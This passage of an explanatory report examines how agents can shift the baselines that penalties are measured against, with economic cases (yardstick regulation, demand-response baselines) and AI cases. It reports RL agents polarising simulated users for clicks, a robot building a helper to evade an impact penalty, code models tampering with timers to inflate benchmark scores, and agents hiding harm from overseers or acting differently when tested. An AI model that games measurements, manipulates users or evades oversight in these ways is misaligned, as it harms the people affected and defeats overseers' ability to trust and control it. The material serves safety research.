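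*Adversarial learning for revenue-maximizing auctions* (2019) removed that help by not telling its bidders how the seller used their bids, so they had to find out by exploring. With two bidders and two objects, the strategic bidder's gain was 54 per cent higher. A trained program can therefore meet all three requirements, at least in a simulation whose designers were looking for this behaviour.

### Changing the user

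A recommender can move its baseline by changing the users whose behaviour is used to estimate it. Carroll and colleagues proposed a penalty that compares users' choices with a prediction of their natural preferences. If a company kept retraining the prediction model on users' clicks while the recommender was running, the recommender could reduce its penalty by shifting users' tastes, because the predictions would gradually move toward the new tastes.

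Kasirzadeh and Evans define user tampering as a recommender changing people's opinions or preferences to get more engagement later. They simulated a recommender that offers a user 30 political articles, one at a time, from a left-wing, centrist or right-wing source, and earns a reward for each click. A "strong left" user starts with a 40 per cent chance of clicking on a left-wing article and a 10 per cent chance of clicking on a centrist or right-wing one. Seeing articles from the opposing side makes a partisan user more likely to click on articles from their own side, up to 75 per cent.

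They trained a Q-learning agent on five types of user, then ran 10,000 further episodes with each. With left-wing users, the agent spent roughly the first quarter of an episode finding out what they liked. It spent the second quarter showing them mostly right-wing articles, which they rarely clicked, and the second half showing them left-wing ones. It did the reverse with right-wing users. Centrists couldn't be polarised in this simulation, and the agent showed them what they already preferred. The agent also used this strategy on types of user it had never met in training.

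For the strong left user, replacing eight left-wing articles with right-wing ones loses the recommender about 2.4 clicks. If that raises the user's chance of clicking from 40 to 75 per cent, the recommender gains 5.25 clicks over the last 15 articles. The gain comes within a few steps and is large compared with the loss, so it is much easier to discover than the gradual savings in the pricing example.

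Manipulation wasn't necessary for a good score. A crude policy that recommended sources at random for ten steps, then stuck with whichever had done best, earned similar rewards. The agent still learned the manipulative policy each time Kasirzadeh and Evans retrained it.

This simulation rewarded the agent for clicks and had no penalty or baseline. It shows that an agent can learn to change the people an estimator would measure, but not that it would do so to mislead the estimator. Kasirzadeh and Evans acknowledge that the polarisation rule was also much simpler than polarisation in real people.

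They also discuss rewarding a recommender for the engagement predicted by a fixed model of the user's original preferences. This removes the incentive to tamper with those preferences, but the model goes out of date. If a user becomes interested in politics on their own, the recommender would keep showing them little of it. Updating the model from the user's clicks would fix that but bring back the incentive, unless someone can separate natural changes from those the recommender caused.

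### Building a helper

Stuart Armstrong describes an extreme way to move the stepwise inaction baseline in *Subagents and impact measures, full and fully illustrated* (2020). In his thought experiment, a robot on a grid is rewarded when any robot reaches a blue button. Its AUP penalty has one auxiliary goal, reaching a red button, and penalizes changes in the robot's ability to reach it. The parts for a second robot lie nearby.

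Doing nothing never incurs a penalty under this baseline, so the first robot can build a helper and stand still while the helper presses the blue button. Only building the helper could incur a penalty, and the robot avoids this by programming the helper to wait two turns before acting. During those turns the robot can still reach the red button as quickly as before, so its penalty is zero. After that, everything the helper does is part of the baseline, because it would happen even if the robot were idle.

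Inaction rollouts make this harder because they simulate the helper's later actions. The robot is idle both in the rollout and in reality, so the helper can't easily behave well in one and badly in the other. In *(In)action rollouts*, Armstrong suggests that the robot could make a tiny movement, at almost no penalty, so that the helper would know it wasn't in the simulated future.

Even without such a signal, he argues, building the helper loosens the penalty. It is like switching to an inaction baseline that starts when the helper is built, and AUP measures only what the first robot could do. The first robot is penalized for gaining the power to press the red button, but the helper can gain that power without penalty as long as it never uses it in a way that changes what the first robot could do.

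A commenter on *Stepwise inaction and non-indexical impact measures* objects that designers could choose auxiliary goals that any active helper would achieve, such as reaching any state other than the one before the helper existed. The helper would achieve this goal in the rollout, so the robot would be penalised for building it. Armstrong replies that this penalty must also be larger than the penalty for doing the job any other way. The commenter accepts this and points out that rollouts can penalise a driver for every turn of the wheel on a winding road. If the penalty is 1 for steering around each of 20 bends and 5 for building a helper once, building the helper still gives the lower total penalty.

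Some measures avoid this weakness. Naiff and Goel summarise Armstrong's results as showing that a helper can get round a penalty for gaining abilities but not one for losing them. Measures that describe the world instead of the agent's own abilities also avoid it if their inaction baseline assumes the agent has done nothing from the start, because they count a change the same way whichever robot caused it.

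Nobody has trained an agent that moves its own baseline this way. The helper's work is already in the baseline, so the first requirement holds, and an agent that plans ahead meets the second. But an agent would struggle to discover the strategy through exploration, because it gains nothing until it has built a working machine with a carefully chosen program. Turner and colleagues' gridworld agents could only move in four directions or do nothing, and they had no parts to build with. Those experiments got good results with the stepwise baseline, but they couldn't have revealed this problem. An agent that can write and launch other programs could build a helper much more easily.

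Naiff and Goel also consider an agent that alters the model it uses to predict the baseline, so that harmful plans appear to have little impact. They think the agent has a stronger incentive to do this than to tamper with a reward in the ordinary way, because a misleading model would also free it to pursue its goals in the real world. In 2023, they found little research on the problem.

### Refreshing the reference policy

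After a reference reset, the model's own behaviour becomes the new baseline, so the first requirement is fully met. The second usually isn't, because training scores each response against the current reference and doesn't reward the response's effect on the next one. The reference still drifts, but the model has no incentive to speed up the drift.

An agent that did plan across resets would behave differently. In the refund example with β at 0.5, a model that maximises each round separately grants 45 per cent of requests in the first round and 86 per cent in the second, after a reset. A model that maximised the total across both rounds would grant 72 per cent and then 95 per cent. Its reward after the penalty would be lower in the first round, at 0.17 instead of 0.25, but higher in the second, at 0.86 instead of 0.68.

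This is only a calculation, and no language model has been shown to behave this way. Population-based training, or developers who choose between training runs by their scores after several resets, could favour such behaviour without any single model planning it, as in the tests by Krueger and colleagues.

### Experiments from 2025 and 2026

No experiment from these two years appears to show a trained agent shifting an estimated penalty baseline. Several do show programs interfering with the measurement of what they actually did, which such a penalty compares with the baseline.

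*CUDA-L1* (2025) describes a model trained by reinforcement learning to write faster code for graphics processors. The timer waited only for the main queue of work, so the model learned to put work in extra queues. In the initial version, 82 of 250 programs (32.8 per cent) did this, and the overall speed-up appeared to be 18-fold. *SOL-ExecBench* (2026), a benchmark that compares such code with the limits of the hardware, rejected 589 submissions from AI agents (14.5 per cent) for cheating. Of these, 134 replaced the functions that measured their running time.

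These tricks earn reward within the same attempt, so an agent doesn't need a long horizon to learn them. Some baselines would be just as vulnerable. If a benchmark timed the reference code on the same machine after the agent's program had run, the agent could move the baseline and immediately raise its score by slowing the reference down. The programs that replaced the timing functions had already done something about as hard. Baselines that respond only over many rounds are probably safer under today's training methods, but the auction results suggest that this depends on how the agent is trained.

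Models sometimes behave differently when they judge that they are being tested, so a test in which a model leaves its baseline unchanged isn't conclusive.

Researchers could run a simple experiment with the pricing example, training the same seller once with a rolling-average baseline and once with a fixed one. With λ at 60, γ at 0.95 and α at 0.1, a seller that never learned to move its baseline would charge about 30 in both versions, and one that learned to do so fully would charge close to 50 with the rolling-average baseline.

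## Designs that withstand a wrong or manipulated baseline

An agent can't move a baseline computed from data it has no influence over. A few designs avoid the problem: a fine on a cartel's sales needs no counterfactual, and an audit of a seller's regret needs no competitive price. Other penalties need a baseline, which could come from the conduct of similar agents.

### Judging a firm by its peers

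If a regulator caps a local monopoly's price at the firm's own cost, the firm has little reason to save money, because every saving lowers the cap. Shleifer (1985), in *A Theory of Yardstick Competition*, proposed setting each firm's price from the costs of identical firms instead. With two firms, the simplest rule is

cap for firm 1 = cost of firm 2, and cap for firm 2 = cost of firm 1

A firm that cuts its costs keeps the whole saving, and it can't raise its own cap. Shleifer showed that under these conditions, firms acting independently cut costs to the efficient level.

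The firms can still collude to raise each other's caps. *Collusion under Yardstick Competition* (Potters, Rockenbach and colleagues, 2004) compares Shleifer's rule with one that caps both firms at the average of their two costs. In the model, managers find it unpleasant to keep costs down, and the efficient cost is 4. Under the average rule, each firm has some influence over its own cap, so competing firms settle at a cost of 13.1. If the firms collude, they choose a cost of 20 under either rule, and each manager's payoff is 400. Without collusion, the payoff is 353 under the average rule but only 144 under Shleifer's, so managers gain much more by colluding under Shleifer's rule. In the experiment, Shleifer's rule led to more collusion and lower total welfare than the average rule.

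A later experiment produced results more favorable to Shleifer's rule. In *Design of Yardstick Competition and Consumer Prices*, Dijkstra, Haan and Mulder (2015) paired 132 students as firms, one twice the size of the other. The students could chat before each round, and the best price for a colluding pair was 12.

| Basis of the cap | Predicted price without collusion | Average price | Rounds in which both chose a cost of 12 |
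|---|---|---|---|
| Other firm's cost | 1.00 | 9.80 | 56% |
| Average of both, equal weights | 6.00 | 10.99 | 71% |
| Average of both, weighted by size | 6.67 | 10.76 | 43% |
| Lower of the two costs | 12.00 | 11.65 | 92% |

Shleifer's rule gave the lowest average price, but that price was still nearly ten times the prediction. Capping both firms at the lower cost did worst. A firm that undercuts the other's cost lowers its own cap by the same amount, so it gains nothing from the saving. The 92 per cent doesn't prove that those students colluded, because firms acting independently would also be expected to choose 12.

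Dijkstra and colleagues then tested more combinations of two or three firms. The average price across all combinations was 9.71 under Shleifer's rule and 10.32 under the size-weighted average, a difference significant only at the 10 per cent level. With two equal firms, the case Potters and colleagues had studied, Shleifer's rule again gave the higher price, though the difference could have been due to chance.

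Adding peers won't necessarily help. *Industry structure and collusion with uniform yardstick competition* (2017) finds that having more equal-sized firms may make collusion easier when all of them face the same average. *Collusion-proof yardstick competition* (Tangerås, 2002) reaches a more hopeful result, that collusion harms society only if firms can commit to paying one another. But its model assumes that firms agree before they learn their private information and can't communicate afterwards. The students in Groningen couldn't pay each other, but they colluded anyway because they could talk and met repeatedly.

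Peers may also differ. Suppose a water company in the hills has to spend £10 more per customer on pumping than one on flat land. If the regulator observes this difference, Shleifer's method can allow for it by adding £10 to the first company's cap and subtracting £10 from the second's. If the regulator doesn't know about it, the company on flat land earns an extra £10 per customer without being any more efficient, and the one in the hills may go bankrupt. Both still have a reason to cut costs, so the regulator might conclude from falling costs that the scheme was working.

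Copies of the same learning program would be very similar peers, but they could drift together, as Arslan and colleagues suspect their pricing agents did.

### Fixing the baseline in advance

A designer can estimate the baseline once and never update it, so even a patient seller gains nothing by raising its price to shift the estimate.

This works only if the agent couldn't influence the original measurement. The Lincoln paper mill could influence its own, and most of its false baseline lasted for months. Data from before the agent knew about the scheme is safer.

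A fixed baseline can go out of date. Suppose the seller faces a quadratic penalty with a weight of 3, in a market where the competitive price equals the unit cost of 20. If the cost falls to 8, the seller's best price is 28.5 under the old baseline, compared with 19.5 under a correct one. If the cost rises to 32, the best price is 31.5 under the old baseline, compared with 40.5 under a correct one. Because 31.5 is below the unit cost, the seller would do better to close.

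Linking the baseline to a published index of material prices would remove much of this error, provided the seller is too small to affect the index. The index wouldn't capture changes that affect only that seller.

The agent also has to believe that the baseline will stay fixed. A seller that expects its baseline to be reviewed in three years has a reason to raise its price before then. Peer comparisons may be less vulnerable to this problem. *Dynamic Yardstick Regulation* shows that a regulator's inability to commit to long-term contracts doesn't matter when the regulated firms face some competition from one another and their private information is correlated. This result doesn't hold for short-term contracts if there is a limit on how much the regulator can make a firm pay.

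### Asking customers for their own baseline

Programmes that pay customers to use less electricity cost more when customers inflate the past use that sets their baselines. Ellman and Xiao, in *Customer Incentives for Gaming Demand Response Baselines*, calculated the effect for hypothetical customers in a programme like one in New York that pays $3 for each kilowatt-hour (kWh) a customer appears to save. A customer with a battery would save 6 kWh over a summer but appear to save 9, so the utility would pay $4.50 for each kWh actually saved. If the customer could predict when the utility was likely to ask for a cut, the utility would pay about $5.10.

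Muthirayan, Baeyens and colleagues (2019), in *A Minimal Incentive-based Demand Response Program With Self Reported Baseline Mechanism*, propose asking customers to state their own baselines. The operator recruits many more customers than it needs and, when power is scarce, calls on some of them at random. Customers who receive a call earn a reward r for each unit by which their use is below their stated baseline. The others earn nothing, and pay a penalty if their use differs from what they stated:

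penalty = λ · (stated baseline − actual use)²

Let p be the chance of a call. Overstating the baseline by one more unit earns r with probability p. With probability 1 − p, it raises the penalty by about 2λ times the gap between the statement and actual use. The customer does best to overstate until the two balance:

p · r = (1 − p) · 2λ · (stated baseline − actual use)

A customer who doesn't get a call can also shrink the gap by using more electricity than it needs. How much more depends on its flexibility, d, which is the change in its use for each dollar change in the price per kWh. Including this extra use, the stated baseline exceeds the true one on average by

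(d + 1/(2λ)) · r · p/(1 − p)

In the paper's numerical example, r is $0.05, p is 10 per cent and the penalty weight is equivalent to a λ of 5. The formula gives an overstatement of 0.0011 kWh for the least flexible customers (d = 0.1) and 0.0028 kWh for the most flexible (d = 0.4). Simulations gave 0.0012 and 0.0028 kWh.

These amounts are small, but the real savings are small too. The least flexible customer saves only 0.005 kWh when called, so the operator pays for 22 per cent more than it gets. The table uses the formula to show that customer's overstatement at other settings, as a share of the real saving.

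| Chance of a call | No penalty | λ = 5 | Extremely heavy penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | No limit | 200% | 100% |
| 10% | No limit | 22% | 11% |
| 1% | No limit | 2% | 1% |

Without a penalty, a customer always earns more by stating a higher baseline, however rare the calls are. Even an extremely heavy penalty can't stop the overstatement, because the customer can avoid the penalty by using enough electricity to make its false statement true. But when calls are rare, the customer has to waste power on many occasions to profit from one call.

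Rare calls are expensive for the operator too, because it has to recruit more customers. If it needs 20 customers to cut their use and p is 10 per cent, it has to recruit 200. In Muthirayan and colleagues' example, where recruiting each customer cost $2, lowering p saved the operator money only until p reached about 10 per cent for large industrial customers and 20 per cent for customers such as shops.

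The penalty also falls on honest customers whose use varies unpredictably, and some of them might refuse to join. Muthirayan and colleagues therefore suggest ignoring small gaps, but this could increase the overstatement by up to the size of the largest ignored gap. If the operator ignored gaps of up to 0.01 kWh, the least flexible customer could overstate its baseline by an extra 0.01 kWh, which is twice its real saving.

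They compare their design with a Californian method that averages use over ten recent days and adjusts for use on the day before the event. A customer who knows about the event a day ahead would inflate that baseline by more than d · r. For the least flexible customer this is 0.005 kWh, more than four times the overstatement under self-reporting. The comparison comes from a model rather than a customer trial, and the model assumes that the operator ignores only very small gaps.

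A carbon scheme could use the same idea to check forecasts of deforestation. Developers would state a forecast for every site they proposed, and the scheme would fund a random selection of them. At the other sites, developers would pay a penalty if the forecast was wrong. They might clear trees there to match an inflated forecast, just as an electricity customer might waste power to match its stated baseline, so the scheme would need to prevent this.

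### Adjusting the penalty weight

Designers who can't improve a baseline can still respond to the harm that occurs under it. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (Overman and Bayati, 2026) introduces Calibrated Collective Oversight, a method that adjusts the penalty weight while an AI agent is in use.

At each step, the agent scores the usefulness of several possible actions. A group of overseers, which can be weaker AI models, also scores each action, along with a cautious baseline action such as doing nothing. The penalty for an action is

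λ · Σ |overseer's score for the action − overseer's score for the baseline action|

The program takes the action with the highest usefulness after the penalty. It then observes the harm, ℓ, on a scale from 0 to 1, and updates the weight:

next λ = λ + η(ℓ − α)

α is the average harm the designer will accept, and η sets the size of each adjustment. If α is 0.05 and η is 0.1, an action with a harm of 1 raises λ by 0.095 and a harmless one lowers it by 0.005, so 19 harmless actions cancel one harmful one.

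The guarantee depends on the baseline action being harmless. At some weight, λ̄, the penalty is so heavy that the agent always takes the baseline action. From then on it does no harm, so λ starts to fall, and it can never rise more than η above λ̄. This limits how often harm can have pushed λ up. If λ starts at λ₀, the average harm over n steps is at most

α + ((λ̄ − λ₀)/η + 1)/n

The limit holds for any sequence of situations, including one an adversary chooses. With α at 0.05, η at 0.1, λ̄ at 1 and λ starting at 0, the limit is 16 per cent after 100 steps and 5.11 per cent after 10,000, so the method guarantees little in a short run.

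The changing weight can compensate for errors in the overseers' scores, including those for the baseline action. Suppose a harmful action is worth up to 4 points more to the agent than the baseline action, and accurate overseers' total scores for the two actions would differ by at least 2 points. A weight of 2 is enough to prevent the harmful action. If the overseers' combined error can be 0.75 on each action, the measured difference may be only 0.5, and a weight of 8 is needed. The program can reach that weight without anyone knowing about the error, but the higher weight also makes the penalty much larger for harmless actions that differ from the baseline.

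Overman and Bayati tested the method on two games from MACHIAVELLI, a collection of text adventures in which players can often get ahead by lying, stealing or hurting people. The agent was the language model Claude Sonnet 4.5, and five copies of a weaker model, Claude Haiku 4.5, scored its options for harm, honesty, autonomy, fairness and trust. The baseline action was the option with the fewest ethical violations. The table shows averages over ten runs of 100 steps.

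| Setting | *Hero of Kendrickstone*: violations | Reward | *Pendragon Rising*: violations | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always take the baseline action | 0% | 35.0 | 0% | 250.0 |
| Target of 5% | 6.2% | 39.5 | 6.1% | 316.2 |
| Target of 10% | 10.9% | 49.0 | 8.2% | 332.2 |
| Target of 15% | 12.7% | 55.5 | 12.0% | 343.3 |
| No penalty | 21.5% | 54.0 | 30.0% | 435.0 |

Violations ended up close to or below the targets. In the first game, a 15 per cent target did not reduce the agent's reward, but in the second it reduced the reward by about a fifth.

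In these games, Claude Sonnet 4.5 counted the violations for each option, and the program used those counts both to choose the baseline action and to measure harm. Harm was the number of violations above the lowest count for any option, so the baseline action always scored zero, even if every option was bad or the counts were wrong.

The method can increase harm if the baseline is unsafe. Suppose the target harm rate is 5 per cent, the agent's preferred action does harm 10 per cent of the time and the baseline action does harm 20 per cent of the time. The preferred action's harm rate is above the target, so λ rises until the agent switches to the baseline action. Harm then doubles, λ rises even faster, and the agent never switches back. A self-driving car could get stuck this way if its baseline action were letting go of the wheel.

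In a coding test, Overman and Bayati tried four ways of choosing the baseline action, and harm stayed between 9.8 and 11.1 per cent with a target of 10. This suggests that the choice between reasonable baselines makes little difference. But at least two of the three options in every case were safe, so the test provides little evidence about a baseline that is usually harmful.

The method also needs someone to observe the harm. Random observation errors matter less as they average out, and delays with a fixed limit add only a temporary amount to the guarantee. Consistent errors are more serious. If the observer misses half of all harmful actions, the program will measure a harm rate of 5 per cent when the true rate is 10. An agent that learned to hide harm could lower its own penalty weight, much as other agents lower their penalties by moving the baseline.

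The coding test didn't examine this possibility. A stronger model wrote three solutions to each of 300 software problems, and half the time it was told to hide a security flaw in the most thorough one. The overseers had to look for the flaw, but the program that updated λ always received correct information about whether the chosen solution contained one. With a 5 per cent target, 5.0 per cent of the chosen solutions had a planted flaw, compared with 55 per cent without oversight. The share of problems solved fell from 29 to 14.3 per cent, only slightly better than the 12 per cent from always choosing the most basic solution.

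Since λ falls after every harmless action, a long safe period makes the agent bolder until it does harm again. The basic update rule allows λ to become negative, which would reward the agent for departing from the baseline, though λ had a floor of zero in the coding test. Overman and Bayati acknowledge that the method isn't well suited to very rare catastrophes. It learns from harm only after it happens, so it doesn't help if the first harmful action is a disaster.

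### Combining several estimates

A designer with several baseline estimators can penalise an action only if all of them call it a deviation, or if any one of them does. Suppose there are three, and each misses 10 per cent of real violations and wrongly flags 10 per cent of innocent actions. If their errors are independent, the expected results for 1,000 actions, of which 50 are violations, are:

| Rule for penalising an action | Violations missed | Innocent actions penalised |
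|---|---|---|
| One estimator flags it | 5 | 95 |
| All three flag it | 13.6 | 1 |
| At least two flag it | 1.4 | 27 |
| Any of the three flags it | 0.05 | 257 |

The best rule depends on how harmful each mistake is. In this example, requiring all three to agree is best if a missed violation is less than about twice as harmful as a false penalty. Requiring two is best if it is between about 2 and 170 times as harmful, and acting on any flag is best above that. An authority that fines firms might therefore want agreement, while the designer of an agent that could do irreversible damage might not. The pessimistic imitator also acts on any warning, so it asks for help more often.

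Shared errors remove much of the benefit of using several estimators. Suppose each of three estimators misses 10 per cent of violations, but in half of those cases all three miss the violation for the same reason, such as contaminated price data. Acting on a flag from any of them then misses about 5 per cent of violations, compared with 0.1 per cent if their errors were independent. Adding a fourth estimator that used the same data would barely help.

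Overman and Bayati add up their overseers' scores instead of counting votes. In a version of the coding test with OpenAI models and a 5 per cent target, the rate of planted flaws fell from 7.1 per cent with one overseer to 4.7 per cent with ten. They also compared their method with a majority vote whose threshold the program kept adjusting to meet the same target. The two did about equally well under steady conditions, but when the share of problems with a planted flaw jumped from 20 to 80 per cent, the vote let through 18.2 per cent and their method 6.1 per cent. The vote adjusted too slowly because it set its threshold using all past data.

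The rule also determines how many estimates an agent has to move. Suppose three methods estimate a but-for price at 24, 30 and 39, and the penalty is heavy enough that the seller charges exactly the highest price that avoids it. If a price is penalized only when it exceeds all three estimates, that limit is 39, and the seller can raise it by inflating any one estimate far enough. If exceeding two estimates is enough, the limit is 30, and the seller has to inflate two estimates to push it above 39. If exceeding one is enough, the limit is 24, and the seller has to inflate all three to push it above 39.

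Acting when any estimate raises a flag is therefore the hardest rule to manipulate, as long as there is at least one estimate the agent can't influence. The students whose cap was the lower of two costs controlled both costs. Former cartel members can raise their own later prices, but they would find it much harder to change prices from before the cartel or prices in a foreign market where they don't sell.
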